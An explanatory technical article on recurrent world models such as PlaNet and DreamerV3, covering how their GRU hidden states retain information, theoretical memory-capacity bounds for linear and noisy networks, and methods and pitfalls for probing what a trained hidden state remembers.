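# What recurrent world models remember: the geometry of their hidden states and how long information persists in them

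## What is a recurrent world model, and what does it mean for its state to remember?

A world model is a neural network that predicts an agent's next observation from the agent's past observations and actions. A recurrent world model stores information about the past in a fixed-size vector, called the hidden state, which it updates once per timestep. Researchers build these models mostly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If the model predicts well enough, the agent can do much of its practice on predicted experience, which is easier to obtain than real experience. How well this practice works depends in part on what information the hidden state retains and for how long.

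An agent sees a red ball on the floor to its left, turns away, faces a blank wall for twenty steps and must then fetch the ball. The twenty images of the wall don't show the ball. This condition is called partial observability, and its standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes the POMDP as a world with a true state $s_t$, which changes according to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ when the agent takes action $a_t$. The agent receives only an observation $x_t$, sampled from $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so it has to base its choices on the whole history of observations and actions.

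That history grows with every step, and a recurrent network replaces it with a fixed-size summary. As *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) points out, a feedforward network with no memory would be enough if every observation showed the full state, but under partial observability the recurrent part becomes essential. Standard benchmarks contain cases similar to the invented ball example. In one task used in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), a fixed camera films a cart that has to swing a pole upright, and the cart can roll out of the picture.

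### The recurrent state-space model

The same 2018 paper introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned model, and with it the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The later Dreamer agents use the same design. For the third of them, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write its core as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent update:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
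\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The recurrent update computes the new hidden state $h_t$ from the previous hidden state, the previous stochastic state $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action. The posterior uses $h_t$ and the current observation to sample $z_t$, a compact code for the current time step. The prior predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the current observation arrives. The decoder predicts the current observation from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and two other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

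The order of these operations matters for measuring memory. The model computes $h_t$ before it takes in $x_t$, so an image first affects the hidden state one step later. The image can reach the hidden state only through $z$, as *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) notes of its own RSSM, where the posterior corrects only $z_t$. The capacity of $z$ can be small. In *ARROW* (2026), a Dreamer-style agent, $z_t$ consists of 32 discrete variables with 32 possible values each, so one sample can carry at most 160 bits. If the encoder leaves the ball out of $z_t$ while the ball is in view, the model cannot recover it at a later step.

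The RSSM splits its state into a deterministic and a stochastic part because either alone has a weakness. A model whose whole state is randomly sampled at each step has trouble retaining information. In theory it could learn to set the noise to zero for the components it needs to keep, but Hafner and colleagues observe that training may not find this solution. A purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures. In their PlaNet experiments, Hafner and colleagues compared the RSSM with purely stochastic and purely deterministic versions on six control tasks. Both parts were important on all six, and the agent did not learn without the stochastic part. They attribute memory over many steps to the deterministic part, which is plausible, but the experiment compared task scores and did not test what information the state retained.

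### How the gate keeps or replaces old content

In PlaNet and Dreamer the function $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, designed for a translation system. Write $v_t$ for the input at a given step (in an RSSM, the previous stochastic state and action), $\sigma$ for a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. The GRU then computes:

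$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r v_t + U_r h_{t-1}) \\
u_t &= \sigma(W_u v_t + U_u h_{t-1}) \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\big(W v_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big) \\
h_t &= u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line lets the state retain information by making each entry a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value $\tilde h_t$, with weights set by the update gate $u_t$. An entry keeps most of its old value when its gate is near 1 and is mostly overwritten when the gate is near 0. Some later implementations swap the roles of $u_t$ and $1-u_t$. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

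How long the state remembers depends strongly on the gate's value. If an entry of the state encodes the ball's position and its gate stays constant for the twenty steps at the wall, about one millionth of the original value survives with a gate of 0.5, 36% with a gate of 0.95, and 82% with a gate of 0.99. The time constant is the number of steps in which a stored quantity shrinks to about 37% of its size, so a gate of 0.95 gives a time constant of about twenty steps. Cho and colleagues remark that because every unit has its own gates, different units can learn to track dependencies over different time scales. The gates alone don't determine how long a value lasts, because the candidate also depends on the old state and can write a fading value back in.

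PlaNet's GRU had 200 units. DreamerV3 has 8,192 at its default size of 200 million parameters. These are split into eight blocks, which allows many memory units without quadratic growth in parameters.

### What training rewards

Nobody tells the network what to store. The training loss asks only for good predictions, and memory appears to the extent that it lowers the loss. For DreamerV3 the loss is, in slightly condensed form,

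$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L = \mathbb E_q \sum_t \Big[ & -\ln p(x_t, r_t, c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
& + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\big) + 0.1 \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\big) \Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $r_t$ now stands for the reward and $c_t$ for the signal that the episode continues. The first term is the reconstruction loss, together with the errors on reward and continuation. The other two contain the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the posterior $q$ from the prior $p$. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds its argument fixed during learning. The first KL term therefore trains the prior to anticipate the posterior, and the second, at a tenth of the weight, nudges the posterior towards codes that are easier to anticipate.

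Reconstruction alone does little to train the model to remember, because the decoder receives a $z_t$ computed from the same image it has to reproduce. Most of the training signal for memory comes from the KL terms. When the agent turns back from the wall, the posterior encodes a red ball on the left. The divergence is small if $h_t$ has kept the ball's position, because the prior then assigns that outcome a high probability. If $h_t$ has lost the position, the prior spreads its probability over more outcomes and the divergence is larger.

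Both KL terms have a floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), a technique called free bits. If the total divergence at a step is already below that floor, a slightly better memory doesn't reduce either term.

For the network to learn from such a penalty, training has to carry the error back through twenty successive state updates to the moment when the ball was in view. This procedure is called backpropagation through time. Running it over whole episodes takes too much computation, so engineers use truncated backpropagation through time, which trains on short segments and stops the error signal at the start of each one. PlaNet used segments of 50 steps and DreamerV3 uses 64. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 in Minecraft at 20 steps per second, so 64 steps cover 3.2 seconds of an episode that can last half an hour.

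DreamerV3 also saves its latent states alongside the recorded experience and starts each segment from the saved state. This carries earlier information into the segment, but the error signal cannot travel back to the steps that stored it. Training therefore never directly teaches the model to store something at step 1 for use at step 500. The model may still remember for that long if the way it learns to retain information over 64 steps also works over longer spans, but this has to be measured.

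### With observations and without

A trained RSSM takes $z_t$ from the posterior when it receives observations, so each new image corrects its state. Without observations, it takes $z_t$ from the prior and continues on actions alone, which is called running open loop, or imagination. Dreamer agents learn their behaviour on imagined sequences of 15 steps, which start from states that the model reached on recorded experience. Hafner and colleagues also show longer runs, in which the model receives 5 images from a maze, a walking robot or Minecraft and then predicts 45 more from the actions alone.

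The agent at the wall receives an image at every step, so it is not in open loop. None of these images concerns the ball, but each one adds new content to $h_t$ and may displace the old. In open loop, no new images displace old content, but the model's errors can accumulate because nothing corrects them. A state might hold up well against one of these problems and badly against the other.

### The lineage

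Recurrent networks that predict an agent's surroundings go back to Schmidhuber's work of 1990. The current wave began with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an image compressor, a recurrent predictor and a very small controller one after another. On a car-racing game, the controller averaged 632 points with only the code for the current frame and 906 with the hidden state as well. The gain need not reflect long memory, since a single frame does not show the car's speed. PlaNet followed later that year with the RSSM and chose actions by searching through predicted futures. Dreamer replaced the search with a policy trained on predicted futures, DreamerV2 made the stochastic state categorical, and DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Some later designs replace the GRU. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) lists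 TransDreamer and STORM, which use a transformer, and *On Memory* (2025) describes R2I, which uses a structured state-space model, a recurrence built for long sequences. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with all three kinds of backbone. Other designs, including *MuDreamer* (2024), *R2-Dreamer* (2026) and Dreamer-CDP, keep the recurrence but do not reconstruct images. NE-Dreamer, from *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), does the same and predicts a compressed code of the next image instead. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares Dreamer, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer with identical recurrent dynamics, so a method for examining $h_t$ in one of them should carry over to the others.

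### Three claims in one word

While the agent faces the wall, a model whose state still contains information about the ball and a model whose state has lost it can produce the same picture of a wall. The difference shows only when the agent turns round, and even then one correct picture might be a lucky guess. What the state retains limits what the model can predict, and so what any agent that relies on it can do, which is why it is useful to examine the state directly. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) reviews studies of other networks, which found that hidden representations can expose information not directly available from the outputs.

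Saying that the state "remembers" the ball can mean that information about the ball is present in the state. The information is present if two histories that differ only in where the ball lay lead to different hidden states, or to different distributions over hidden states. This is a weak claim, because even the one millionth that remains after repeated multiplication by a gate of 0.5 counts, provided that the computer's arithmetic can resolve it.

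A stronger claim is that the information is readable: some simple function of $h_t$ returns the ball's position. Researchers test this with a probe, a separate model trained to predict a chosen quantity from frozen hidden states. Information can be present but unreadable, like the text in an encrypted file. A good probe score is weak evidence of memory without controls, because the current image may already show the quantity being predicted.

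A failed probe can also mislead if it tests for information the agent doesn't need. Suppose the floor slopes and the ball may have rolled. The agent then needs a belief state, the probability distribution over the world's true states given all past observations and actions. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that if the environment's rules are known, an exact belief state is enough to predict future observations and to compute the value of every action. Such a state may discard where the ball was at step 3 and keep only where it probably is now. A probe for the old position would then score poorly even though the model's memory holds everything the agent needs.

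The last claim is that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by editing, removing or swapping part of the hidden state and observing what the model then does. If they change "left" to "right" in $h_t$ and continue running the model, the ball should appear on the right. For recurrent world models, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires a single edit to start the intended trajectory, not just change an immediate readout, and to have a different effect from random and wrongly aimed edits.

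A hidden state must contain any information that a probe can decode from it or that the model uses, but the decodable information may differ from the information used. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Probes decoded solution-dependent features with about 90% accuracy at the final step, yet deleting the directions that the probes relied on had about as little effect as deleting random ones. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in a vision transformer that counts objects, some middle-layer representations influenced the count even though probes could barely decode it from them. Neither network is a world model, so these results show that such differences are possible, but not how often they occur in an RSSM.

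## How much of the past can a recurrent state hold in principle?

A hidden state has a fixed number of entries, which new inputs share with all earlier ones. How much the state can hold can be calculated exactly only for networks much simpler than an RSSM. The standard case is a linear network, whose update only multiplies by constants and adds, with one random number as input at each step. World models are more complex, but this case shows which quantities determine how fast a memory fades.

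### Linear memory capacity

Jaeger proposed the usual measure in 2001 for echo state networks, a type of recurrent network in which engineers leave the recurrent weights at random values and train only a linear readout. He restates the results in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*. Write $y_t$ for the number that enters at step $t$, drawn independently of all the others. For each lag $k$, one fits the weighted sum of the state's entries that best reconstructs $y_{t-k}$, the input from $k$ steps ago. The squared correlation between the reconstruction and the true input is the capacity at that lag, and the linear memory capacity (MC) is the total:

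$$
m(k) = \max_{w}\ \mathrm{corr}^2\big(w^\top h_t,\ y_{t-k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{MC} = \sum_k m(k)
$$

A value of 1 means perfect recall and 0 means none. Jaeger proved that a network of $N$ units has a capacity of at most $N$, and the reason is geometric. Independent inputs are uncorrelated, so we can treat the inputs at different lags as perpendicular unit vectors. The entries of the state span at most $N$ dimensions, and $m(k)$ is the squared length of vector $k$'s projection onto that space. These squared lengths add up to at most $N$. The argument does not need a linear update, so it also covers a GRU, as long as the inputs are independent and the readout is linear.

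A linear network with randomly drawn weights reaches the full $N$ with probability one. Nonlinear networks usually fall short. Jaeger trained a network of 20 sigmoid units to reproduce its input from 20 steps earlier. With input weights of ±0.1, the mean squared error was 0.12. This exceeded the variance of the inputs, about 0.083, so the network recalled nothing useful. With input weights of ±0.001, the error fell to 0.0063, about 8% of the variance. Very small inputs keep the units in the nearly straight part of their response curve, so the network behaves almost linearly.

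### One unit, and a chain of units

The smallest possible memory is a single unit with the update $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + y_t$, where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Unrolling it gives $h_t = y_t + a\,y_{t-1} + a^2 y_{t-2} + \dots$ If the inputs have variance 1, the state has variance $1/(1-a^2)$ and its covariance with the input from $k$ steps ago is $a^k$. Therefore

$$
m(k) = a^{2k}(1-a^2), \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} m(k) = 1
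$$

The total is 1 whatever the value of $a$. (Jaeger starts the sum at $k=1$, which would give $a^2$ here. In an RSSM the current image has not yet reached $h_t$, so the most recent image available is at lag 1.)

With $a = 0.95$, the time constant is $-1/\ln a \approx 19.5$ steps, and the contribution of an input has a half-life of $-\ln 2/\ln a \approx 13.5$ steps. The memory curve $m(k)$ contains the square of this contribution, so it halves in 6.8 steps. A time constant read from a curve of squared correlations is therefore half the time constant of the stored value.

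As with the gate of 0.95, 36% of the ball's contribution survives the twenty steps at the wall, but $m(20)$ is only about 0.013 because the twenty later inputs are added to the old one and a linear readout cannot separate them. A slower unit hardly helps, because it also retains the later inputs for longer. The best $a$ for lag 20 is about 0.976, which raises $m(20)$ to 0.018.

The bound limits the total of $m(k)$ over all lags but does not determine how that total is spread across them. In a chain of $N$ units, the first unit takes in the new input and every other unit copies the previous value of the unit before it. The state then contains the last $N$ inputs, so $m(k)$ is exactly 1 for those inputs and 0 for anything older. The total is $N$, as in a random linear network, but the memory curve has no tail. At the other extreme, Jaeger describes a 400-unit network whose memory curve extends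 far beyond lag 400 but is only about 0.5 at the shortest lags.

The bound also depends on the readout being linear. If a single unit has $a = 0.5$ and its inputs are either 0 or 1, the inputs are the binary digits of $h_t$. A computer that stores $h_t$ to 24 binary digits therefore retains roughly the last 24 inputs. A suitable nonlinear decoder could recover all of these, although the linear capacity is still 1.

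### Why measured capacities disagree with the theory

Many published measurements contradict these results. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, traced the disagreement to numerical error. The capacity of a linear network equals the rank of the matrix with columns $b, Wb, \dots, W^{N-1}b$, where $W$ is the matrix of recurrent weights and $b$ is the vector of input weights. For randomly drawn weights that rank is almost surely $N$, but some earlier studies reported lower capacities and recommended designs, such as sparse weights, to raise them. Repeated multiplication by $W$ tends to turn the columns towards the same few directions, and rounding error then hides the differences between them. Both simulations and direct calculation can therefore give values that are too low or too high.

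Jaeger had already run into this problem with a random linear network of 400 units, which should have had a capacity of 400. He measured about 120 and attributed the shortfall to rounding errors in the update. Ballarin and colleagues are right that such a measurement is little guide to the network's design. But rounding errors in the update permanently remove information from the state, and a better formula for capacity cannot recover it. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, point out that reading older inputs from a random network takes exponentially large output weights, which makes the capacity unusable in large systems. For a real hidden state, $N$ is therefore an upper limit that holds in exact arithmetic, and the usable capacity may be far lower.

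Overfitting is another, simpler source of overestimates. A readout fitted on 400 state entries over 4,000 time steps reaches a squared correlation of about 0.1 by chance at lags where the state retains nothing. Over 1,000 such lags, this adds about 100 to the total unless the researcher scores the readout on data not used to fit it.

### Noise and the Fisher memory curve

Linear memory capacity mostly reflects interference between inputs. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, studied how much of an input survives noise inside the network. Their network is

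$$
h_t = W h_{t-1} + b\,y_t + \eta_t
$$

where $b$ has length 1 and $\eta_t$ is fresh noise of variance 1, independent in every unit. The Fisher memory curve is

$$
J(k) = b^\top (W^k)^\top C^{-1} W^k b, \qquad C = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} W^j (W^j)^\top
$$

The vector $W^k b$ is the trace that an input of size 1 leaves after $k$ steps, and $C$ is the covariance of the accumulated noise. $J(k)$ therefore gives the strength of the trace relative to the noise in the same directions. It is the Fisher information in the present state about the input $k$ steps ago, which measures how strongly a small change in that input would shift the probability distribution of $h_t$. The calculation treats all other inputs as known, which removes the interference they cause in $m(k)$, where they are unknown. Changing the noise variance from 1 to $\varepsilon$ divides every $J(k)$ by $\varepsilon$.

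With one unit, $C = 1/(1-a^2)$ and $J(k) = a^{2k}(1-a^2)$. The formula for $J(k)$ is the same as before because noise and later inputs accumulate in a single unit in the same way. With more units, the two measures differ.

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Symmetric matrices and rotations are examples. Along its eigenvectors, a normal network splits into $N$ separate one-unit memories with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The input is divided among them in shares $|b_i|^2$ that add up to 1, and each of them receives its own noise at full strength. Hence

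$$
\sum_{k} J(k) = \sum_i |b_i|^2 \sum_k |\lambda_i|^{2k}\big(1-|\lambda_i|^2\big) = \sum_i |b_i|^2 = 1
$$

By this measure, a normal network with a thousand units has no more total memory than a single unit, though it can spread the same total differently over time.

The chain is not normal. If each unit multiplies what it passes on by a gain $g$, the input from $k$ steps ago sits in unit $k+1$ with strength $g^k$, together with noise from that unit and all the units before it. This gives $J(k) = g^{2k} / (1 + g^2 + \dots + g^{2k})$. For a chain of 100 units the formula yields:

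| Gain per unit | Total Fisher memory | Size of an input of 1 at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 12.1 | 125 |
| 2 | 75.3 | about 6 × 10²⁹ |

Amplification helps because the signal enters only at the start while noise enters throughout, so the signal is already large when the later noise is added. According to the slides of Ganguli's talk *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, the total stays constant as $N$ grows for gains below 1, grows like $\log N$ at a gain of exactly 1, and grows in proportion to $N$ for gains above 1. The total cannot exceed $N$ in any linear network.

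The last column of the table shows the scheme's weakness, since no real unit can output 10²⁹. Ganguli and colleagues showed that when units saturate, the total cannot exceed $\sqrt{N}$, and that a chain of progressively wider layers can reach this limit because no unit has to carry a large signal. In their example, about 9,000 units in 135 layers retain a sequence for 135 steps. The limit assumes that the units stay in the near-linear part of their range. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (2012) drops this assumption and finds a lifetime proportional to $(N/I)/\log(N/I)$ when the network has to store $I$ bits per step. Strong nonlinearity makes that network more tolerant of noise, so nonlinearity does not always harm memory, although Jaeger's experiments might suggest that it does. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016)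 likewise calculates that random nonlinear networks have the highest capacity when small differences between states grow at first but the network is not yet chaotic.

White and colleagues calculated how noise affects linear capacity in large networks whose matrix is a random rotation followed by a slight shrinking. When the noise is fixed and small, $m(k)$ stays above one half for at most about $1/(e\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise variance in each unit and $e \approx 2.718$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this limit is about 37 steps, and adding units does not extend it. Memory grows in proportion to $N$ only if the noise variance per unit falls as $1/N$.

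Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, tested whether any of this matters for trained nonlinear networks. They initialized networks with chains or normal matrices, then let training change the weights freely. In one task, networks of 100 units had to reproduce ten symbols at the end of a 500-step sequence. None of the 594 runs that started from normal matrices reached the success criterion, compared with 46 of the 462 (10%) that started from a plain chain. Starting from a chain was therefore still unreliable, and the networks had no gates. Training also made initially normal networks less normal, which suggests that non-normal structure is useful.

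### A fixed budget over a finite time

The Fisher curve above sums noise over an infinite past, so it breaks down for a pure rotation, in which neither signal nor noise ever fades. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, stops the sum after $n$ steps. With $C_n$ for the noise accumulated by then, the total Fisher memory of an input that enters along direction $b$ is

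$$
b^\top M_n b, \qquad M_n = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (W^k)^\top C_n^{-1} W^k
$$

The diagonal entries of $M_n$ add up to $N$ for every matrix $W$ and every horizon $n$. The total, averaged over all directions in which an input could enter, is therefore 1. In a normal network it is 1 in every direction, while in a non-normal one it is higher in some directions and lower in others. In the 100-unit chain with gain 1, for example, the total is 5.2 for an input fed into the first unit and 0.01 for the same input fed into the last. In Lee's examples, with 32 units and a moderately distorted rotation, the total was about 4.3 in the best direction and about 0.045 in the worst.

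Scalar inputs can all enter along the best direction, but a world model receives a code with hundreds of entries. The more directions these entries occupy, the closer the average across those directions has to come to 1. Non-normal structure may still favour some contents over others, but not all of them.

For a pure rotation, $J_n(k)$ equals $1/n$ at every lag. After 2,000 noisy steps, the first input is still present at full strength, but the state contains only 1/2,000 as much Fisher information about it as when it arrived. In another test, relevant to probes, Lee cut a store off from further input and noise. The store kept all its information, but a decoder fitted at one delay fell to chance at others because the stored pattern had moved within the state. A decoder that followed this movement recovered the stored decisions. These results concern linear networks with Gaussian noise, and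 Lee leaves open whether trained nonlinear models find the favourable directions.

### The curse of memory

Capacity describes what a network can store, but not whether it can reproduce a given dependence on the past. Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this question for linear networks in continuous time. The target is an output that weighs past inputs by a function $\rho(s)$ of their age $s$:

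$$
\text{target: } \int_0^\infty \rho(s)^\top x_{t-s}\, ds \qquad\qquad \text{network: } \int_0^\infty c^\top e^{Ws} U\, x_{t-s}\, ds
$$

Here $U$ and $c$ are the input and output weights. The network's weighting is a combination of exponentials, so it must approximate $\rho$ with exponentials. If the target fades exponentially at rate $\beta$ and is smooth to order $\alpha$, some network with $m$ units has an error of at most a constant times $1/(\beta m^\alpha)$. This bound shrinks as units are added and grows as the target fades more slowly.

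Li and colleagues find that if the dependence fades more slowly than any exponential, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the length of the memory, and training by gradient descent slows down exponentially as well. They call this the curse of memory. Memory lengthens quickly as the decay slows. If the influence of an input fades as $s^{-\omega}$ after $s$ steps, it falls to 1% after 100 steps when $\omega = 1$, after 10,000 steps when $\omega = 1/2$, and after 100 million when $\omega = 1/4$.

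The exponential case is arguably the natural one for an object that someone might move. If there is a fixed chance at each step that someone moves the ball in the room, the value of knowing its old position fades exponentially. Fading is slower when a world contains objects with very different chances of moving, from a rolling ball to a wall. The guarantee for exponential fading is an upper bound on the error, so smaller networks may do better than this bound. For instance, units with time constants of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps can together approximate slow fading over a limited range.

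### Where world models depart from the theory

The inputs to a world model are vectors, and successive ones are correlated. Suppose that DreamerV3's 8,192 units received ARROW's 160-bit codes, whose 32 variables contribute 31 independent numbers each, 992 in total. If successive codes were unrelated, the bound of $N$ would allow complete linear recall of only about eight of them, although 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each have enough bits for more than 800. Real observations are far more repetitive. Twenty images of the same wall contain little more information than one, and a state that has stored one of them can reconstruct the rest. With correlated inputs, the sum of $m(k)$ can therefore exceed $N$, and a high score at a long lag does not necessarily mean that the state stored anything that long ago.

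A recurrent state can also hold a longer history when most inputs are zero. According to Ganguli's slides, if only a fraction $f$ of the inputs are nonzero, a network can recall a number of steps on the order of $N/(f \ln(1/f))$, which is well above $N$ for small $f$. The decoder has to exploit the sparsity, which a linear readout cannot do.

Gates change the one-unit calculation. Suppose a gated unit follows $h_t = u_t h_{t-1} + (1-u_t)\,y_t$, and its gate $u_t$ is 0 when the ball is in view and 0.99 during the twenty steps at the wall. After those steps, the squared correlation between the unit's state and the ball's input is 0.998, compared with 0.018 for the best unit with a constant $a$. The squared correlations over all lags still sum to 1, but the ball's input now accounts for almost all of that total. Since the gate depends on the input and the state, no single time constant describes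 such a unit.

Noise also enters an RSSM in a different place. Apart from rounding errors, it comes from the sampled $z_t$, so it passes through the same weights as the signal. The limit of 1 for normal networks assumes separate noise in every unit, so it does not apply directly. The location of the noise can matter a great deal. *Efficient communication over complex dynamical networks* shows that sufficiently non-normal networks can entirely cancel the effect of noise at the readout if the inputs are suitably encoded.

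The largest difference is that linear memory capacity counts every input equally, while training favours inputs that improve predictions. *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks* (2017) studies how the two goals diverge when inputs are correlated over time. Random flicker in the image of the wall would take up as much linear capacity as the ball's position, but only the position helps the model predict what the agent will see when it turns round.

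## How do you test what a hidden state remembers?

The theory of linear networks cannot predict what a trained RSSM retains, so researchers have to measure it. They usually do this with probes fitted at many lags. To find out how long a state retains the ball's position, one would proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the trained world model, so that the test cannot change what it stores.
2. Run the model on held-out episodes, which were not part of its training data. At every step, save $h_t$ and the true value $q_t$ of the quantity of interest, here the ball's position according to the simulator.
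3. Choose a lag $k$ and pair each $h_t$ with $q_{t-k}$.
4. Assign about 80% of the episodes to a training set and the rest to a test set.
5. Fit a probe $g_k$ that predicts $q_{t-k}$ from $h_t$ on the training set, and score it on the test set.
6. Repeat with a new probe for every lag and plot the score against the lag. The result is the memory curve.

For numerical quantities the usual score is

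$$
R^2(k) = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \big(q_{t-k} - g_k(h_t)\big)^2}{\sum_t \big(q_{t-k} - \bar q\big)^2}
$$

where $\bar q$ is the average value. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If the probe is linear and $q_t$ is the network's own input, $R^2(k)$ estimates the linear capacity $m(k)$.

Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring hidden states are nearly identical. If step 200 of an episode is in the training set and step 201 is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the episode. Slowly changing signals also provide fewer independent samples than time steps. If two unrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, 500 steps protect against a chance correlation about as well as 50 independent samples.

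The researcher also has to choose a frame of reference. When the agent turns right, a ball on its left ends up behind it, although the ball has not moved in the room. A state might encode the ball's position relative to the agent or to the room. Converting one into the other requires the agent's heading and some trigonometry, so a linear probe can succeed in one frame and fail in the other.

### Other quantities to probe for

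A fixed lag is awkward when objects come into view at irregular times. The researcher can instead group the hidden states by the number of steps since the ball was last visible and score the probe separately for each group. These scores come closer to measuring the memory an agent needs, but the groups are not random samples. Long absences may come mostly from large rooms or episodes in which the agent got stuck, and the probe's task may be harder or easier there for reasons other than the length of the absence.

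Some facts stay the same for a whole episode, such as the ball's colour or the maze layout that the Memory Maze benchmark probes for. These facts have no single lag, so one plots the score against the time since the episode began, or since the agent last saw the relevant evidence. Each episode supplies one independent label, so 800 training episodes of 500 steps give the probe 400,000 state-label pairs but only 800 independent labels. A linear probe on DreamerV3's 8,192 units has about ten times as many weights as there are independent labels, so it can fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random.

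In an RSSM, one can also probe $h_t$, $z_t$ and the two together to see where old information is readable. Because $z_t$ depends partly on $h_t$, it can contain old information too, but only information that was in $h_t$. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probed DreamerV3 on simple control tasks using the 512 entries of $h_t$ and the 1,024 entries of $z_t$ together, so its scores don't show which of the two held the information. For $z_t$, it used the posterior's probabilities instead of the sampled categories. The next hidden state receives only the sample, so a probe on the probabilities may pick up details that the model never stores.

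### Memory signatures

An early version of the lagged probe comes from work on language models. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) studied GRUs and LSTMs, an older type of gated network, that predict text one character at a time. They trained the models on the works of Shakespeare or on *Wall Street Journal* articles, then froze them. For each layer and lag, they fitted a separate decoder to identify the character the model had read that many steps earlier. The resulting table of accuracies, by lag and character, is called a memory signature.

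Recall fell continuously as the lag grew, at different rates for different characters. Raising the number of units from 80 to 640 increased recall considerably and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 15%. GRUs recalled slightly less than LSTMs with the same number of units, possibly because GRUs have fewer parameters.

In four-layer language models, recall also declined from each layer to the next. Deeper layers might have lost the information or encoded it in a form that is harder to decode. Koppula and colleagues doubled the depth of the decoders for the last two layers, which raised accuracy by less than 5%. This suggests the information was lost, although a somewhat deeper decoder is a weak test of what a layer contains. The pattern was reversed in a speech recogniser, where recall was much higher in the last encoder layer than in the first.

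They found that recall of a character correlated poorly with how well the model predicted it. One GRU was relatively poor at predicting when a "q" would come next but recalled past ones comparatively well, and for "y" it was the other way round. This makes sense, because how predictable a character is depends on the text before it, while storing it is useful only for predicting the text after it. A world model might likewise be unable to predict that a ball will appear but still benefit from storing its position once it has. Low prediction error on a quantity is therefore not evidence that the state retains it.

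The recall scores are harder to interpret, because a decoder that can read "ueen" from the state can infer the "q" before it even if the state no longer stores that letter. Koppula and colleagues did not compare their decoders with one that receives only the latest character, so their curves mix recall with inference from later text.

### When the present predicts the past

The same problem is worse in world models, because most physical quantities change slowly. Suppose that $q_t$ is visible in every observation and follows a first-order autoregressive process with a step-to-step correlation of 0.9:

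$$
q_t = 0.9\,q_{t-1} + \epsilon_t
$$

where $q_t$ has variance 1 and $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise. Substituting the equation into itself five times gives $q_t = 0.9^5 q_{t-5}$ plus noise that is unrelated to $q_{t-5}$. The correlation between the two values is therefore $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Correlation works in both directions, so the best linear guess at the old value is 0.59 times the current one, and it reaches

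$$
R^2 = (0.9^5)^2 = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35
$$

A probe can thus explain about 35% of the variance from five steps ago with no memory at all. For slower quantities the effect is much larger:

| Lag | $R^2$ from the current value, correlation 0.9 | $R^2$ from the current value, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 0.37 |

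Someone who saw only the last column, plotted as a memory curve, might conclude that the model has a long and gently fading memory.

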